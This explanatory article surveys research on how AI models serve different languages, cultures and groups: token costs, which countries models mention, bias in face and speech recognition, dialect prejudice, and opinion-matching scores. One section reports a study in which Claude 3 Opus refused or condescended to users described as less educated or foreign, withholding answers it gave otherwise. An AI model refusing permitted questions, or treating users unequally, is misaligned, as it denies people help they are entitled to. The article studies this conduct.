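Claude scored 2.7 points lower on INCLUDE than on Global MMLU. Local knowledge may be a little harder for the model, but the two tests also cover different languages and contain different questions, and the regional exams may just be difficult. A fairer test would compare questions on local and general subjects in the same language, or compare the model's marks with those of people who sat the same exam. The averages show that Claude is no longer ignorant of local material across the board, but not whether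 a few languages remain far behind.

Questions about everyday life have exposed wider gaps than exams. *Why are all LLMs Obsessed with Japanese Culture?* (Fernandez de Landa, Perez-Almendros and Camacho-Collados, 2026) reviews several tests of this kind. On BLEnD, which covers topics such as food, family and leisure in 16 countries and 13 languages, performance differed sharply between languages with a lot of online text and those with little. On CulturalBench, models scored well below humans, especially on under-represented regions. These results suggest that everyday questions and exams can give different results, but they are weaker evidence of how large the gap is now, because both tests predate the current models.

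### Why some languages cost more

A model that answers equally well in two languages may still be more expensive to use in one of them. Models read and write text in tokens, which range from a fragment of a character to a whole word. Developers choose the list of tokens before training. A common method starts with single bytes, the units in which computers store text. It finds the pair of neighbouring tokens that occurs most often in a large sample of text, merges that pair into a new token, and repeats this until the list reaches a set length.

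If most of the sample is in English, common English words soon become single tokens, while the equivalent words in Amharic stay in several pieces. The script adds to the problem because the usual encoding for web text uses one byte for a plain Latin letter but three for an Amharic or Hindi character. Words in those scripts therefore start out in more pieces and need more merges to become single tokens.

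Companies that build on a model usually pay by the token, so the relative cost of a language is easy to define:

relative cost = tokens needed in that language ÷ tokens needed for the same text in English

If a clinic's question and the model's answer take 1,000 tokens in English and 2,500 in Amharic, the Amharic version costs 2.5 times as much. The answer also takes longer to appear, because models write one token at a time, and the exchange fills more of the limited space a model has for text. A clinic in Addis Ababa would have to pay the extra cost from a much smaller budget than a clinic in London has.

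Longer token lists built from more languages reduce the difference. People with a flat monthly subscription don't pay more for extra tokens, although they may reach a usage limit sooner. Long reasoning also uses tokens, and the near-equal scores in Anthropic's latest table all come from the setting that uses the most reasoning. The scores therefore don't show how good an answer a Yoruba speaker would get for the price of a quick answer in English.

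### Which countries appear when nobody names one

A model that can answer many questions about Ghana may still never mention it unless asked. Stepanyan, Verma and colleagues (2026) tried to measure this tendency in *Scaling Cultural Resources for Improving Generative Models*. The researchers, most of them at Google, compiled lists of dishes, festivals, clothes, landmarks, historical events, athletes and sports teams from 29 countries. They then asked Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o to respond to 35 vague prompts, such as a request for dishes to recommend to a friend who is a chef, and recorded whether each answer included anything from each country's lists.

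Each score below is the percentage of answers that contained something from a given country, averaged over the seven topics. One answer can count for several countries, so the scores don't add up to 100%.

| Country | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 63% | 53% |
| Argentina | 37% | 38% |
| China | 34% | 42% |
| India | 33% | 39% |
| Japan | 15% | 22% |
| Ghana | 9% | 14% |
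| Indonesia | 6% | 7% |
| Morocco | 3% | 13% |
| Nigeria | 3% | 5% |

The United States came first by a wide margin with both Gemini and GPT-4o. Population doesn't fully explain the results. Indonesia, with more than 280 million people, barely appeared, while Argentina, with fewer than 50 million, scored higher than India with Gemini and nearly as high with GPT-4o. Wealth doesn't fully explain them either, since South Korea scored only 7% and 8%.

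Averages over topics hide large differences between them. Ghanaian festivals appeared in 64% of GPT-4o's answers about festivals, but its answers about food, landmarks and sport included nothing from Ghana. Sport accounts for much of Argentina's high score with Gemini, since 88% of Gemini's answers about athletes included an Argentine.

The method leaves room for error. Much of the material came from Wikidata, a public database with gaps, and from an older version of Gemini. Local people checked only the least popular 30% of the items that Gemini suggested, and an item stayed on the list if one of three checkers approved it. Colombian athletes reportedly appeared in 96% of Gemini's answers about athletes, the same share as American ones. This is hard to believe, and some famous names may have matched entries on Colombia's list by accident.

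Thin lists are a less convincing explanation for the low scores of Indonesia and Ghana, because both were among nine countries where local people contributed extra dishes, clothes and festivals. But there are only 35 prompts, and their wording matters. One of the five history prompts asks about exploration and colonisation, which is bound to favour some countries.

### America or Japan?

Fernandez de Landa and colleagues asked a similar question and got a different answer. They wrote 1,320 open questions on 66 subjects, from family values to commodity markets, and translated them into 24 languages. They left the place blank in each question and told the model to choose one. Eight models answered all 31,680 versions, and another model, GPT-4o mini, identified the places in each answer. It was right on 98% of the 264 answers the researchers used to check it.

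Models mostly chose a country where the language of the question is official. Such countries made up about two-thirds of the choices overall, from 43% for Cohere's Command-R to 78% for GPT-4o mini. Among the other countries, Japan was mentioned most often (13,261 times), followed by the United States (9,518), India, China and France. Egypt was the only African country among the twelve the study lists as most mentioned.

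Those totals exaggerate Japan's lead because the study excluded mentions of a country in answers to questions in its own language. In English, this removes mentions of the United States but keeps mentions of Japan. In the 22 languages that are official in neither country, Japan's lead is smaller, at 10,368 mentions to 8,782. Japan led in 11 of those languages and the United States in the other 11, including Korean, Hindi and Swahili.

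The tilt towards Japan is strongest in English, where Japan had 2,893 mentions, equal to 27% of the answers. All the countries with English as an official language had 31% combined. The figure for Japan was about 20% in Chinese and 0.3% in Hausa, so an English speaker who asks one of these models for an example from somewhere in the world is far more likely to hear about Japan than a Hausa speaker is.

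The home-country rule partly explains why the United States dominates one study and Japan the other, since the Google team's prompts were in English and its American results all counted. The studies also asked different kinds of questions. A model asked for popular sports teams tends to list the most famous ones, and a list can include both American and Japanese items. A model asked to choose a single place for a question about neighbours or traditional dances may favour a country that English-language writing treats as having an unusually distinctive culture.

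The results also depend on the model. Japan's lead over the United States was largest for Llama 4 Maverick, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3-Next. GPT-4o mini mentioned the United States more often than Japan, and Gemini 2.5 Flash mentioned them equally often. These two are smaller models from the same families as those in the Google study, so the two studies conflict less than their headline findings suggest. In both studies, a few countries receive most of the coverage, and most of Africa receives very little.

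Fernandez de Landa and colleagues also examined when in training the tilt appears. Using English questions, they compared base models, which have only been pretrained, with finished versions of the same models. The finished models usually named more countries but concentrated more heavily on a few. Llama 3.1 8B went from 109 countries to 174, while its evenness score fell from 0.78 to 0.66. A score of 1 means that every country gets the same number of mentions, and 0 means that one country gets them all.

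The researchers could also examine the stages in between for OLMo, a family of open models. Most of the change happened during supervised fine-tuning, the part of post-training in which a model learns to imitate example answers. The evenness of OLMo 2 7B dropped from 0.84 to 0.63 at that stage and barely changed afterward. The larger OLMo 2 32B fell from 0.77 to 0.65, then recovered to 0.71 in later stages.

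This suggests, but doesn't prove, that Japan appears often in the example answers. It also fits the finding of Sahu and colleagues that instruction data contains much less cultural material than web text. But a base model can only continue a text, so the researchers had to turn each question into a sentence for it to complete, and this change of prompt may by itself have changed the spread of countries. Gemma 2 9B was also an exception to the pattern, as its answers were spread slightly more evenly across countries after post-training.

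### Do models stress what residents stress?

Mentioning a country more often is an improvement only if its people would recognise the description. *Cultural Authenticity* (MacMurray van Liemt, Davani and colleagues, 2026), another Google study, compared how models describe nine countries with what residents said mattered most in their own culture. The countries were Brazil, France, Germany, India, Indonesia, Italy, Japan, Mexico and South Korea.

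The residents had answered an open survey question about the artifacts, practices or other attributes they considered most important. A model labeled their answers using 11 categories, such as cuisine, customs and religious rituals, plus one for everything else. The researchers call each category's share of a country's labels, taken together, the country's Cultural Importance Vector. For comparison, they gave each of 85 prompts five times to Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku, and noted which categories each of the 425 answers about a country mentioned.

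Residents talked most about buildings and places, such as temples, shrines and monuments, which made up 45% of the labels on average. Customs made up 14%, cuisine 7%, and values and beliefs 7%. These shares varied widely by country. Cuisine accounted for 14% of the French labels but only 1.4% of the Indian ones. Communication, which includes language and gestures, made up 14% in South Korea and under 1% in India.

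The models' profiles were much flatter, with similar weight on every category. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku also tended to match residents less well in countries culturally more distant from the United States, but Gemini showed no such trend. Because the comparison covers only nine countries, a couple of unusual ones could create or hide such a trend.

MacMurray van Liemt and colleagues compare the models' descriptions to a tourist's view, which fixes on exotic surface features and misses a society's deeper priorities. Their numbers don't fit this comparison well, because the residents' clear favourite was buildings and places, which are what tourists come to see. The residents also gave values and beliefs slightly less weight than an even split across categories would, which is about 9%.

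The flatness may come largely from the method. A survey answer is often a few words long and mentions one or two categories, while a chatbot's answer can be several paragraphs long. If every answer mentions five categories, none of them can have more than a fifth of the total, so buildings could never reach 45%, however highly the model rated them. It would be fairer to ask the models for equally short answers to the same question.

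The same problem affects the study's evidence for a bias that the models share through their training. The researchers subtracted the residents' profile from each model's profile and found that the errors of different models had correlations of about 0.97. But if two models both produce flat profiles, subtracting the same residents' profile from each will leave nearly identical errors, whatever the models learned from. The high correlation shows that the models' profiles have a similar shape, which long answers would give them anyway.

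### From facts to useful help

A study presented at ICML, a leading machine learning conference, tested whether models capture how cultures resemble one another. According to *Why every language model struggles with the same culture questions* (2026), an article from the Abu Dhabi university MBZUAI, the researchers asked eight models the same questions about 170 countries in nine areas, including food, religion, holidays and currency. They recorded the probability each model gave to every possible answer for each country, then used these to compare which countries the model treated as similar.

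One measure of the resulting map estimates how many distinct patterns it contains, and the other estimates how much the countries agree. Currencies should have many patterns and little agreement, because most countries have their own. Religion should have few patterns, with countries falling into separate blocks. The researchers expected food to have many patterns but also clusters of similar countries, since neighbours share ingredients and dishes.

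All eight models treated each country's cooking as unrelated to its neighbours', as if food were specific to one country the way a currency is. Models with more parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, are usually more capable, but size didn't help here. The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama scored better than the 70-billion one. The study included no large closed models and tested only in English, so it doesn't show whether Claude or GPT-6 would make the same mistake.

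The human evidence is also limited, because it comes from 80 people, five from each of 16 regions, and not from all 170 countries. They ranked the nine areas by how much they expected answers to vary between countries. They put convenience foods near the common end but national dishes near the country-specific end, close to currency. Their expectations about national dishes were therefore not so different from the models'.

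None of these scores measures what people achieve with a model's help. The ICML researchers came closer with an experiment on recipes. Ten volunteers described their breakfast habits, and GPT-4o played users based on these volunteers in 1,200 conversations with six models. An automated judge rated how well each recipe suited the user and how much effort the model had first made to understand the user. Llama models, which had done well on the map of similarities, asked better questions and gave more fitting recipes. Gemma models did worse, despite strong scores on tests of cultural facts.

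Seven of the volunteers then rated some of the conversations without knowing which model was which, and ranked the models much as the judge had. But they were not impressed by the recipes, many of which were clichés or small variations on a single dish, so even the better models had not served them especially well.

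## Do models serve all groups within a country equally well?

Models don't serve all groups within a country equally well, and an average score can hide very large gaps. In a 2018 test, one company's face analysis software misidentified the sex of more than a third of darker-skinned women but almost no lighter-skinned men. Some face analysis software has since improved, but speech recognition still makes more errors with minority accents of English. Chatbots from 2024 gave some users worse answers when given descriptions of those users, but it is less clear how today's chatbots behave.

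### What an average hides

Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), in *Gender Shades*, tested three commercial programs that label a face as male or female. The usual test sets were poorly suited to comparing skin colours. For example, only 4.4% of the people in IJB-A, a set released by the US government, were darker-skinned women. The researchers therefore collected official photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist determined each person's skin type on a six-point scale, and the three darkest types counted as darker skin.

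The table gives the percentage of each group that each program got wrong. (The paper defines its error rate a little differently, but the figures add up only on this reading.)

| Group | Share of test | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women | 21.3% | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker-skinned men | 25.0% | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 23.3% | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
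| Lighter-skinned men | 30.3% | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| Everyone | 100% | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |

The figure for everyone is an average of the four groups, weighted by their share of the test. For Microsoft:

0.213 × 20.8 + 0.250 × 6.0 + 0.233 × 1.7 + 0.303 × 0.0 ≈ 6.3

If Microsoft's program kept its error rate for each group but was tested on IJB-A's mix of people, its overall error rate would be only 2.2%. A company can therefore report a lower error rate by testing on fewer people from the groups where its software makes more errors.

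Testing by sex and by skin colour separately would have revealed a problem but not its size. Microsoft's program was wrong for 10.7% of women and 12.9% of darker-skinned people, but for 20.8% of darker-skinned women. Face++, from a Chinese company, was wrong for 16.5% of darker-skinned people, almost all of them women. It was slightly more accurate for darker-skinned men than for lighter-skinned men.

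The African photographs were often of lower quality than the European ones, which could explain some of the gap. South Africa allows a fairer comparison because its members of parliament have many skin types and were photographed in much the same way. Among them, Microsoft's program misclassified 23.8% of the darker-skinned women and none of the other members.

Testing every combination of traits soon becomes impractical. Two sexes and two skin-type groups make four combinations. Adding five age bands, three levels of education and whether someone has a disability makes 120, which would leave an average of about 11 of the 1,270 politicians in *Gender Shades* in each. With 11 people, the margin of error for a rate near 50% is about 30 percentage points. A test also can't reveal a gap for a trait nobody recorded, and *Gender Shades* compared people only by sex and skin type.

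### Face recognition since *Gender Shades*

Public criticism seems to have prompted the named companies to improve. According to *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026), a 2019 follow-up found that they had updated their programs and substantially reduced the gaps, especially for darker-skinned women.

Other programs still do worse with women. *Aesthetics as Structural Harm* (2026) tested three gender classifiers on faces from image generators. One of them, DeepFace, correctly classified at least 98.5% of the male faces. Among women generated by Stable Diffusion 2.1, it correctly classified 68.7% of those meant to look happy and 11.3% of those meant to look unhappy. But a generated face has no sex beyond the word in the prompt, so some of these errors may come from the generator, which may have produced unhappy women who look like men.

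Mistakes matter more when police use face recognition to look for suspects. The National Physical Laboratory (2025), a British measurement institute, tested the software that searches the UK's Police National Database, which holds more than 19 million custody photographs. One of its measures was the false positive identification rate, or how often a search for someone who isn't in the database returns a match.

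At a lower setting of the software, the rate was 0.04% for White people, 4% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people, according to Eastern Eye's *Home Office admits tech bias as facial recognition checks fail minorities*. The average for Black people is misleading because the rate was 0.4% for Black men and 9.9%, or about one search in ten, for Black women.

The setting determines how alike two faces must be before the software reports a match. A stricter setting produces fewer false matches but misses more real ones. Liberty Investigates' *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* reports that the bias had been known for over a year, and that forces successfully argued against a more accurate option because it gave them fewer potential suspects. Part of the gap therefore resulted from a choice people made after the software was built.

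The government has since chosen a program from another company, Idemia, for a new national service. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the laboratory's tests reports that this program has settings at which it is highly accurate, with no significant variation between demographic groups. Trained operators will still check its results.

Models don't always perform worse for the same groups. Essex Police (2026) describe two studies of a live system that scans passers-by for people on a watchlist. Both found that it recognised Black men better than any other group, though only one reported the difference as statistically significant. For a Black man on the watchlist, better recognition means a higher chance of being stopped.

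### Speech recognition and African American English

African American English is a variety of English with its own regular grammar and pronunciation, which many Black Americans speak. Researchers measure how well software transcribes it with the word error rate:

word error rate = (words substituted + words left out + words added) ÷ words spoken

If somebody says "he a pastor" and the software writes "he's a pastor", it has substituted one word out of three, an error rate of 33%.

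In *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition*, Koenecke, Nam and colleagues (2020) tested systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on recorded interviews. They matched 2,141 clips of 73 Black speakers with as many clips of 42 White speakers by the speaker's age and sex and the clip's length. The average error rate was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for White speakers. Black men had the highest rate, at 41%, followed by Black women at 30%, White men at 21% and White women at 17%. The group with the most errors therefore differs between speech recognition and face analysis.

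The gap in usable transcripts was wider than those averages suggest. The error rate was above 50% for 23% of the clips of Black speakers, compared with 1.6% of the clips of White speakers. People with hearing loss rely on automatic captions, and people who can't type rely on dictation. A Black man with a motor impairment might therefore be among the users who most need the software and are most likely to find it useless, but the study didn't report results by disability.

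Dialect seems to matter more than race itself. Black speakers in Rochester, New York, used few features of African American English, and their median error rate was 20%, close to the 18% for White speakers in Sacramento. In Princeville, North Carolina, where speakers used about four times as many of these features per word, the median was 38%.

Koenecke and colleagues then looked for the part of the software responsible for the gap. Speech systems of that time generally combined a language model with an acoustic model, which deals with sounds. The systems' vocabularies included nearly 99% of the words each group used, and publicly available language models predicted the Black speakers' sentences slightly better. But when Black and White speakers said identical phrases, the error rate was still about twice as high for the Black speakers. That points to differences in pronunciation and rhythm.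 The researchers thought the likely cause was too little audio from Black speakers in the training data, which they could not inspect.

All the White speakers lived in California and all the Black speakers in the East, so regional accents could account for some of the difference. Scott, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems*, avoided this problem by comparing speakers who were all from Washington State. Across four commercial systems, the average error rate was 15% for White speakers, 20% for African Americans, 21% for members of the Yakama, a Native American people, and 23% for Mexican Americans. However, each group had only four speakers, who read out lists of words, and the tests date from 2022.

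Newer systems still have this problem. *Connecting the Dots* (2026) found that notable speech models released between 2021 and 2025 did worse on minority accents of English than on standard ones. Mojarad and Tang (2026), in *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English*, cite evidence from 16 systems released in those years that the gap isn't reliably shrinking.

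Mojarad and Tang also ran their own test of five models on 10,036 utterances by African American speakers. They looked at one feature of the dialect's pronunciation, dropping the last consonant of a word such as "test", and one feature of its grammar, leaving out "is" or "are", as in "she happy". A dropped consonant mostly affected the transcription of that word, while a missing verb did more to raise the error rate of the whole utterance. Larger or better-trained versions of a model made fewer errors overall, but they didn't consistently reduce the effect of either feature.

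### Judging people by their dialect

A language model may understand a dialect well and still judge the people who write in it more harshly. In *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) tested 12 models, from GPT-2 to an early version of GPT-4. They gave each model tweets in either African American English or standard American English, and measured how likely the model was to continue with a particular adjective, job or verdict about the writer. The prompts never mentioned race. In one set of tests, the standard American English tweets were translations of the African American English ones, so the meaning stayed the same.

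The models matched writers of African American English with less prestigious jobs than writers of standard American English. In an imaginary trial where a tweet was the only evidence, they favoured conviction for 68.7% of the African American English tweets and 62.1% of the standard ones. When the prompt stated that the defendant had committed murder, they preferred a death sentence to a life sentence in 27.7% of cases with African American English tweets and 22.8% of cases with standard ones.

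Asking the models directly about African Americans would not have exposed this, because GPT-4 responded with words such as "intelligent" and "ambitious" even though it associated the dialect with "suspicious" and "aggressive". GPT-3.5, which OpenAI trained with human feedback, gave more flattering direct descriptions than GPT-3, but its associations with the dialect were almost the same. The researchers also tested whether a general bias against dialects or non-standard spelling could explain the results, and concluded that this was not an adequate explanation.

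Courts don't sentence people based on a tweet, and the percentages depend on forcing a model to choose between two outcomes. Hiring is a more realistic worry, because employers already use AI to screen applicants. But the newest model in the study is several generations old, so its figures don't show how prejudiced current chatbots are.

### When a chatbot knows who is asking

In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) tested whether chatbots answer the same question differently for different people. They put a short, mostly invented self-description of a user before each multiple-choice question. The questions came from SciQ, a set of 1,000 science exam questions, and TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that often tempt people into common misconceptions.

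The table shows the percentage of SciQ questions that three models answered correctly in one of the experiments.

| Description of the user | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.2% | 95.6% | 88.7% |
| Highly educated, US | 95.4% | 94.1% | 67.4% |
| Less educated, US | 96.2% | 91.7% | 74.3% |
| Highly educated, Iran | 96.0% | 94.8% | 77.0% |
| Less educated, Iran | 95.4% | 69.3% | 66.0% |

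Claude's score fell by 26 points for the less educated Iranian but by less than one point for the highly educated one. GPT-4's score barely changed here, though it fell by two to three points with another set of less educated users. Llama did badly here even for the highly educated American. But in another experiment, with six descriptions adapted from those of real PhD students, it scored slightly higher than with no description (89% to 91%). The wording of the descriptions, and not just the user's education, may therefore have lowered Llama's scores in the table. On TruthfulQA, all three models were less accurate for less educated users and for non-native speakers of English in the main experiment.

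Refusals explain part of Claude's drop. It declined to answer 10.9% of questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.6% when the user was not described. For example, it refused to tell a user described as a Russian villager which kind of bomb releases the most heat, but answered "nuclear" when given no description. The researchers judged 44% of its refusals to less educated users to be condescending or mocking.

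Some of that may be a misunderstanding rather than contempt. The invented users were close to caricatures, such as a Texan who "didn't get much schoolin'". In several replies, Claude wrote in the first person about its own village or lack of schooling. It had apparently taken the user's description as a character to play, and a character who never studied biology might well get a biology question wrong.

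The gap between men and women is smaller, but role-play explains it less well. For highly educated users, the researchers made male and female versions of each description by changing only the name. Claude averaged 79.5% on TruthfulQA for the men and 77.4% for the women.

People rarely introduce themselves before asking a science question, but chatbots can now remember details from earlier conversations, and the way people write can also reveal a lot about them. In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) studied how writing in less fluent English affects the answers people get. They had a language model translate real chatbot requests from Chinese speakers, mostly for help with writing, into English of varying quality. Another model then rated the answers of 34 open-weight models, which anyone can download, on a five-point scale.

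Less fluent requests received worse answers. The researchers scored fluency on several four-point scales, including vocabulary, grammar and how well the writer develops the ideas. Each additional point on a scale was associated with an answer that scored 0.04 to 0.14 points higher. Going from the bottom of a scale to the top would correspond to a gain of 0.12 to 0.42 points, while a model ten times larger scored about 0.21 points higher. The answers did not repeat the spelling mistakes in the requests, but they tended to be poorly organised when the request was.

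This study is the closest recent successor to the work of Poole-Dayan and colleagues, but it isn't a replication. It doesn't vary the user's education or country, and it leaves out the closed models behind the most popular chatbots. The imperfect English was machine-generated, and the ratings agreed only moderately with human ones (correlation 0.55). A request with poorly developed ideas also gives a model less to work with, so a worse answer doesn't necessarily indicate unequal treatment.

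### Why more data closes only some gaps

Outside researchers can't change what Microsoft or OpenAI trains on, but they can train their own models on medical images and vary the mix of patients. *Effect of Demographic Bias on Skin Lesion Classification* (2026) did this for skin lesions, with training sets that ranged from all men to all women. It reported accuracy for each sex as the AUC, the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen positive case a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one.

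Models trained only or mostly on men did better on men, and an ordinary model trained only on women did better on women. Too few examples of a group can therefore cause a gap, and more examples should help, as Koenecke and colleagues suggested for speech recognition. But when the training set contained both sexes, the models tended to do better on men whatever the share of women. The researchers suspect that body hair and skin texture contribute. A version of the model designed to ignore the patient's sex didn't solve the problem.

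Poor labels cause a different kind of failure. *Fairness through Feedback* (2025) describes a 2019 test in which commercial face analysis services did worse on transgender people and could not classify non-binary people at all, because the only labels were "male" and "female". Adding more photographs with the same two labels would not enable the services to classify non-binary people. Labels can also be wrong. In experiments by Ceccon and colleagues, mislabelled incomes widened the gap between women and men.

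Some inputs are harder to process. Camera makers have often set their defaults for lighter skin, so a photograph of a darker face may contain less detail, and training can't recover detail the camera didn't capture. The South African comparison suggests that photo quality wasn't the main problem in *Gender Shades*, but that study used official portraits taken in good light. In speech, Mojarad and Tang cite a study of Irish in which the system served some dialects better than others even though the training data was balanced between dialects.

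More data is least likely to help when a model infers who somebody is and treats them differently. Claude 3 Opus could produce the answers it withheld from less educated users, since it gave those answers when it had no description of the user. Hofmann and colleagues found that larger models predicted text in African American English better than smaller ones did, but were also more prejudiced against the people who wrote it.

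## Whose opinions do models express, and whose should they express?

Models' answers to survey questions tend to be closer to public opinion in the United States, Canada and Chile than in Egypt or Myanmar, even when the model comes from China. Within a country, which groups a model matches best depends on the questions. It is harder to say whose opinions a model should match. Average human opinion is the simplest answer, but the average depends on how much weight each country gets, and following it would sometimes mean repeating majority views that deny other people's rights.

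### From a survey question to a score

A language model has to respond when someone asks whether divorce is acceptable, even though it doesn't hold opinions as a voter does. Researchers measure such responses using multiple-choice questions from opinion surveys, which thousands of people have already answered. For each question, they compare how the model's answers are spread across the options with how people's answers are spread.

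Researchers commonly obtain the model's spread of answers in two ways. They can read the probability the model gives each option as its next word, for example 70% for A and 20% for B. They can also ask the model to write the percentages itself, which works even when a company hides the probabilities.

The usual comparison is the opinion match score, which many papers call an alignment score:

opinion match score = average over all questions of [1 − W ÷ (N − 1)]

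N is the number of options, and W is the Wasserstein distance, the least movement needed to turn one distribution of answers into the other. Moving every answer by one option gives a distance of 1.

Suppose a question has four options, from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree". People's answers split 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, and the model's split 0%, 10%, 30% and 60%. To turn the first spread into the second, we move 10% of the answers from the first option to the fourth, which is three steps, and another 10% from the second option to the fourth, which is two steps:

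W = 0.10 × 3 + 0.10 × 2 = 0.5

The largest possible distance with four options is 3, so the score is 1 − 0.5 ÷ 3, or 0.83. A score of 1 would mean a perfect match.

The formula accounts for the order of the options. If everybody answers "a great deal", a model that answers "a fair amount" scores better than one that answers "not at all". But high scores are easy to get, since a model that put 25% on every option would also score 0.83 in this example. Differences between scores are therefore more informative than any single score.

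### Two early studies

*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) introduced this score together with OpinionQA, a set of 1,498 questions from polls by the Pew Research Center, an American research organisation. The paper compared nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs with the US public and with 60 groups within it, such as Democrats and people aged 65 or over. Every group matched the public better than any model did.

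Training on human feedback seemed to make the match worse. The table compares an OpenAI model that had only been pretrained with a later one that had also been trained on human feedback.

| Model | Very conservative | Moderate | Liberal |
|---|---|---|---|
| davinci (pretraining only) | 0.772 | 0.792 | 0.774 |
| text-davinci-003 (with human feedback) | 0.661 | 0.705 | 0.721 |

The later model leaned liberal only in the sense that its match with liberals fell less than its match with conservatives. Scores fell for all groups because the model usually put more than 99% of its probability on a single option. For example, it gave Joe Biden an approval rating above 99%, higher than his rating among actual Democrats. A model can pick a group's most popular answer every time and still match the group poorly, because it leaves out the members who disagree.

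All nine models poorly matched the opinions of some groups, including widowed people, people who often attend religious services, and people aged 65 or over. Santurkar and colleagues point out that, by OpenAI's published account, almost none of the raters for a related model were over 65.

In *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (2023), Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues extended the method beyond the United States. Their dataset, GlobalOpinionQA, has 2,556 questions from Pew's international surveys and the World Values Survey, which has covered people's values and beliefs in many countries since 1981. They measured similarity with a different formula, which ignores the order of the answer options, so their scores aren't comparable with those from OpinionQA.

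One study tested a single model from Anthropic, trained mostly on English text and on the ratings of North Americans. The model's answers were closest to public opinion in the United States, Canada, Australia and some countries in Europe and South America.

The model was closest to American opinion overall, but far from it on some questions. When asked whether a good democracy or a strong economy is more important, the model gave "a strong economy" a probability of about 1%, while 41% of Americans, 49% of Turks and 83% of Russians chose it.

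### Comparing models with 66 countries

Those models are long obsolete. Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026) made a much broader comparison using newer models in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*. They took 144 opinion questions from the 2017–2022 round of the World Values Survey, which covered more than 1,000 people in each of 66 countries and regions. They had eight models write a percentage for each answer option, and calculated the opinion match score for every country.

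GPT-5, the best of the eight models, averaged 0.862 across the 66 countries. The researchers report country scores in most detail for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model. It matched the United States best, at 0.897, followed by Chile at 0.895. Its lowest scores were 0.786 for Egypt and 0.788 for Myanmar. On average, the model's answers were about twice as far from Egyptian opinion (1 − 0.786 = 0.214) as from American opinion (1 − 0.897 = 0.103).

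China was among the six countries that DeepSeek-R1 matched worst. The next table shows six of the models' scores for China and Germany when the questions were in English and the prompt didn't mention a country.

| Model | Developer | China | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | OpenAI, US | 0.835 | 0.883 |
| Qwen2.5 | Alibaba, China | 0.827 | 0.854 |
| Llama 3 | Meta, US | 0.824 | 0.844 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek, China | 0.817 | 0.854 |
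| GPT-4 | OpenAI, US | 0.815 | 0.847 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek, China | 0.795 | 0.828 |

All six models, including the three Chinese ones, matched German opinions better than Chinese opinions, and an American model matched Chinese opinions best. A developer's nationality is therefore a poor guide to the opinions its model expresses. The reason may be that Chinese and American companies train on much of the same web text, but the study didn't test this. Scores for China rose when the researchers asked in Chinese, and most of the other languages they tried likewise raised the scores for the countries where they are spoken.

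Mongolia and Slovakia had two of DeepSeek-R1's six highest scores, which is surprising because neither supplies much of the world's online text. The reason may be that opinion in these countries is close to the world average. When Liu and colleagues compared each country with the average of all the human answers, that average matched Mongolia, Slovakia and Chile even better than the model did. They suggest a more complicated explanation, that the model picked up these countries' views indirectly from regional media.

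Liu and colleagues used the same average as a benchmark for every country, and called a country "under-aligned" if the model matched it less well than the average did. Most countries were under-aligned, especially developing ones such as Egypt, Libya and Myanmar, while the model matched some rich countries better than the average did.

The first half of that result is less serious than it sounds, because an average of many countries' answers is bound to be fairly close to most of them, and almost any other set of answers will match most countries less closely. It matters more that the exceptions were mainly rich countries, since random errors would not tend to favour them.

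The researchers also compared GPT-5's and DeepSeek-R1's answers with earlier rounds of the survey, using 75 questions that appeared in all three rounds since 2005. Both models matched the latest round best. The comparison covered only a small set of countries that the models already matched well, but it suggests that the models express fairly recent opinion rather than an average of everything people have written.

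### Does the supply of online text explain the gap?

Kazemi, Gerhardt and colleagues (2024), in *Cultural Fidelity in Large-Language Models*, tested whether a language's presence online is linked to how well a model imitates its speakers. They had GPT-4o answer 94 questions from the World Values Survey in 21 languages, each time as a citizen of a particular country would. They counted an answer as an error if it differed from the real average by at least half of that average.

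The number of websites in a language, on a logarithmic scale, accounted for 44% of the variation in error rates for GPT-4o and 72% for GPT-4 Turbo, a slightly older model. The languages with the least online text had more than five times the error rate of those with the most.

The study's definition of an error is odd because it depends on where an answer falls on the scale. A model's answer of 6 out of 10 counts as an error if the real average is 4 but not if it is 8, though it is off by two points both times. The study also left out Mandarin, which had an unusually high error rate despite having far more websites than languages such as Hausa. Including it would probably have weakened the link between a language's number of websites and its error rate.

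Even a strong correlation wouldn't prove that more text would fix the problem. Many of the countries with little text online are also poor or censor the internet. The researchers found the largest errors in Nigeria, Zimbabwe, Ethiopia and Tajikistan, and noted that most score badly on internet freedom. Where people can't write what they think, more web text may not bring a model closer to their opinions.

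### Religion in Asia

A country's overall score can hide lower scores on particular subjects. *Mind the Gap* (Shankar, S P and colleagues, 2026) used Pew surveys from 12 Asian countries and territories to test whether models do worse on religion. GPT-4o mini had a match score of 0.952 on non-religious questions and 0.902 on religious ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.946 and 0.899.

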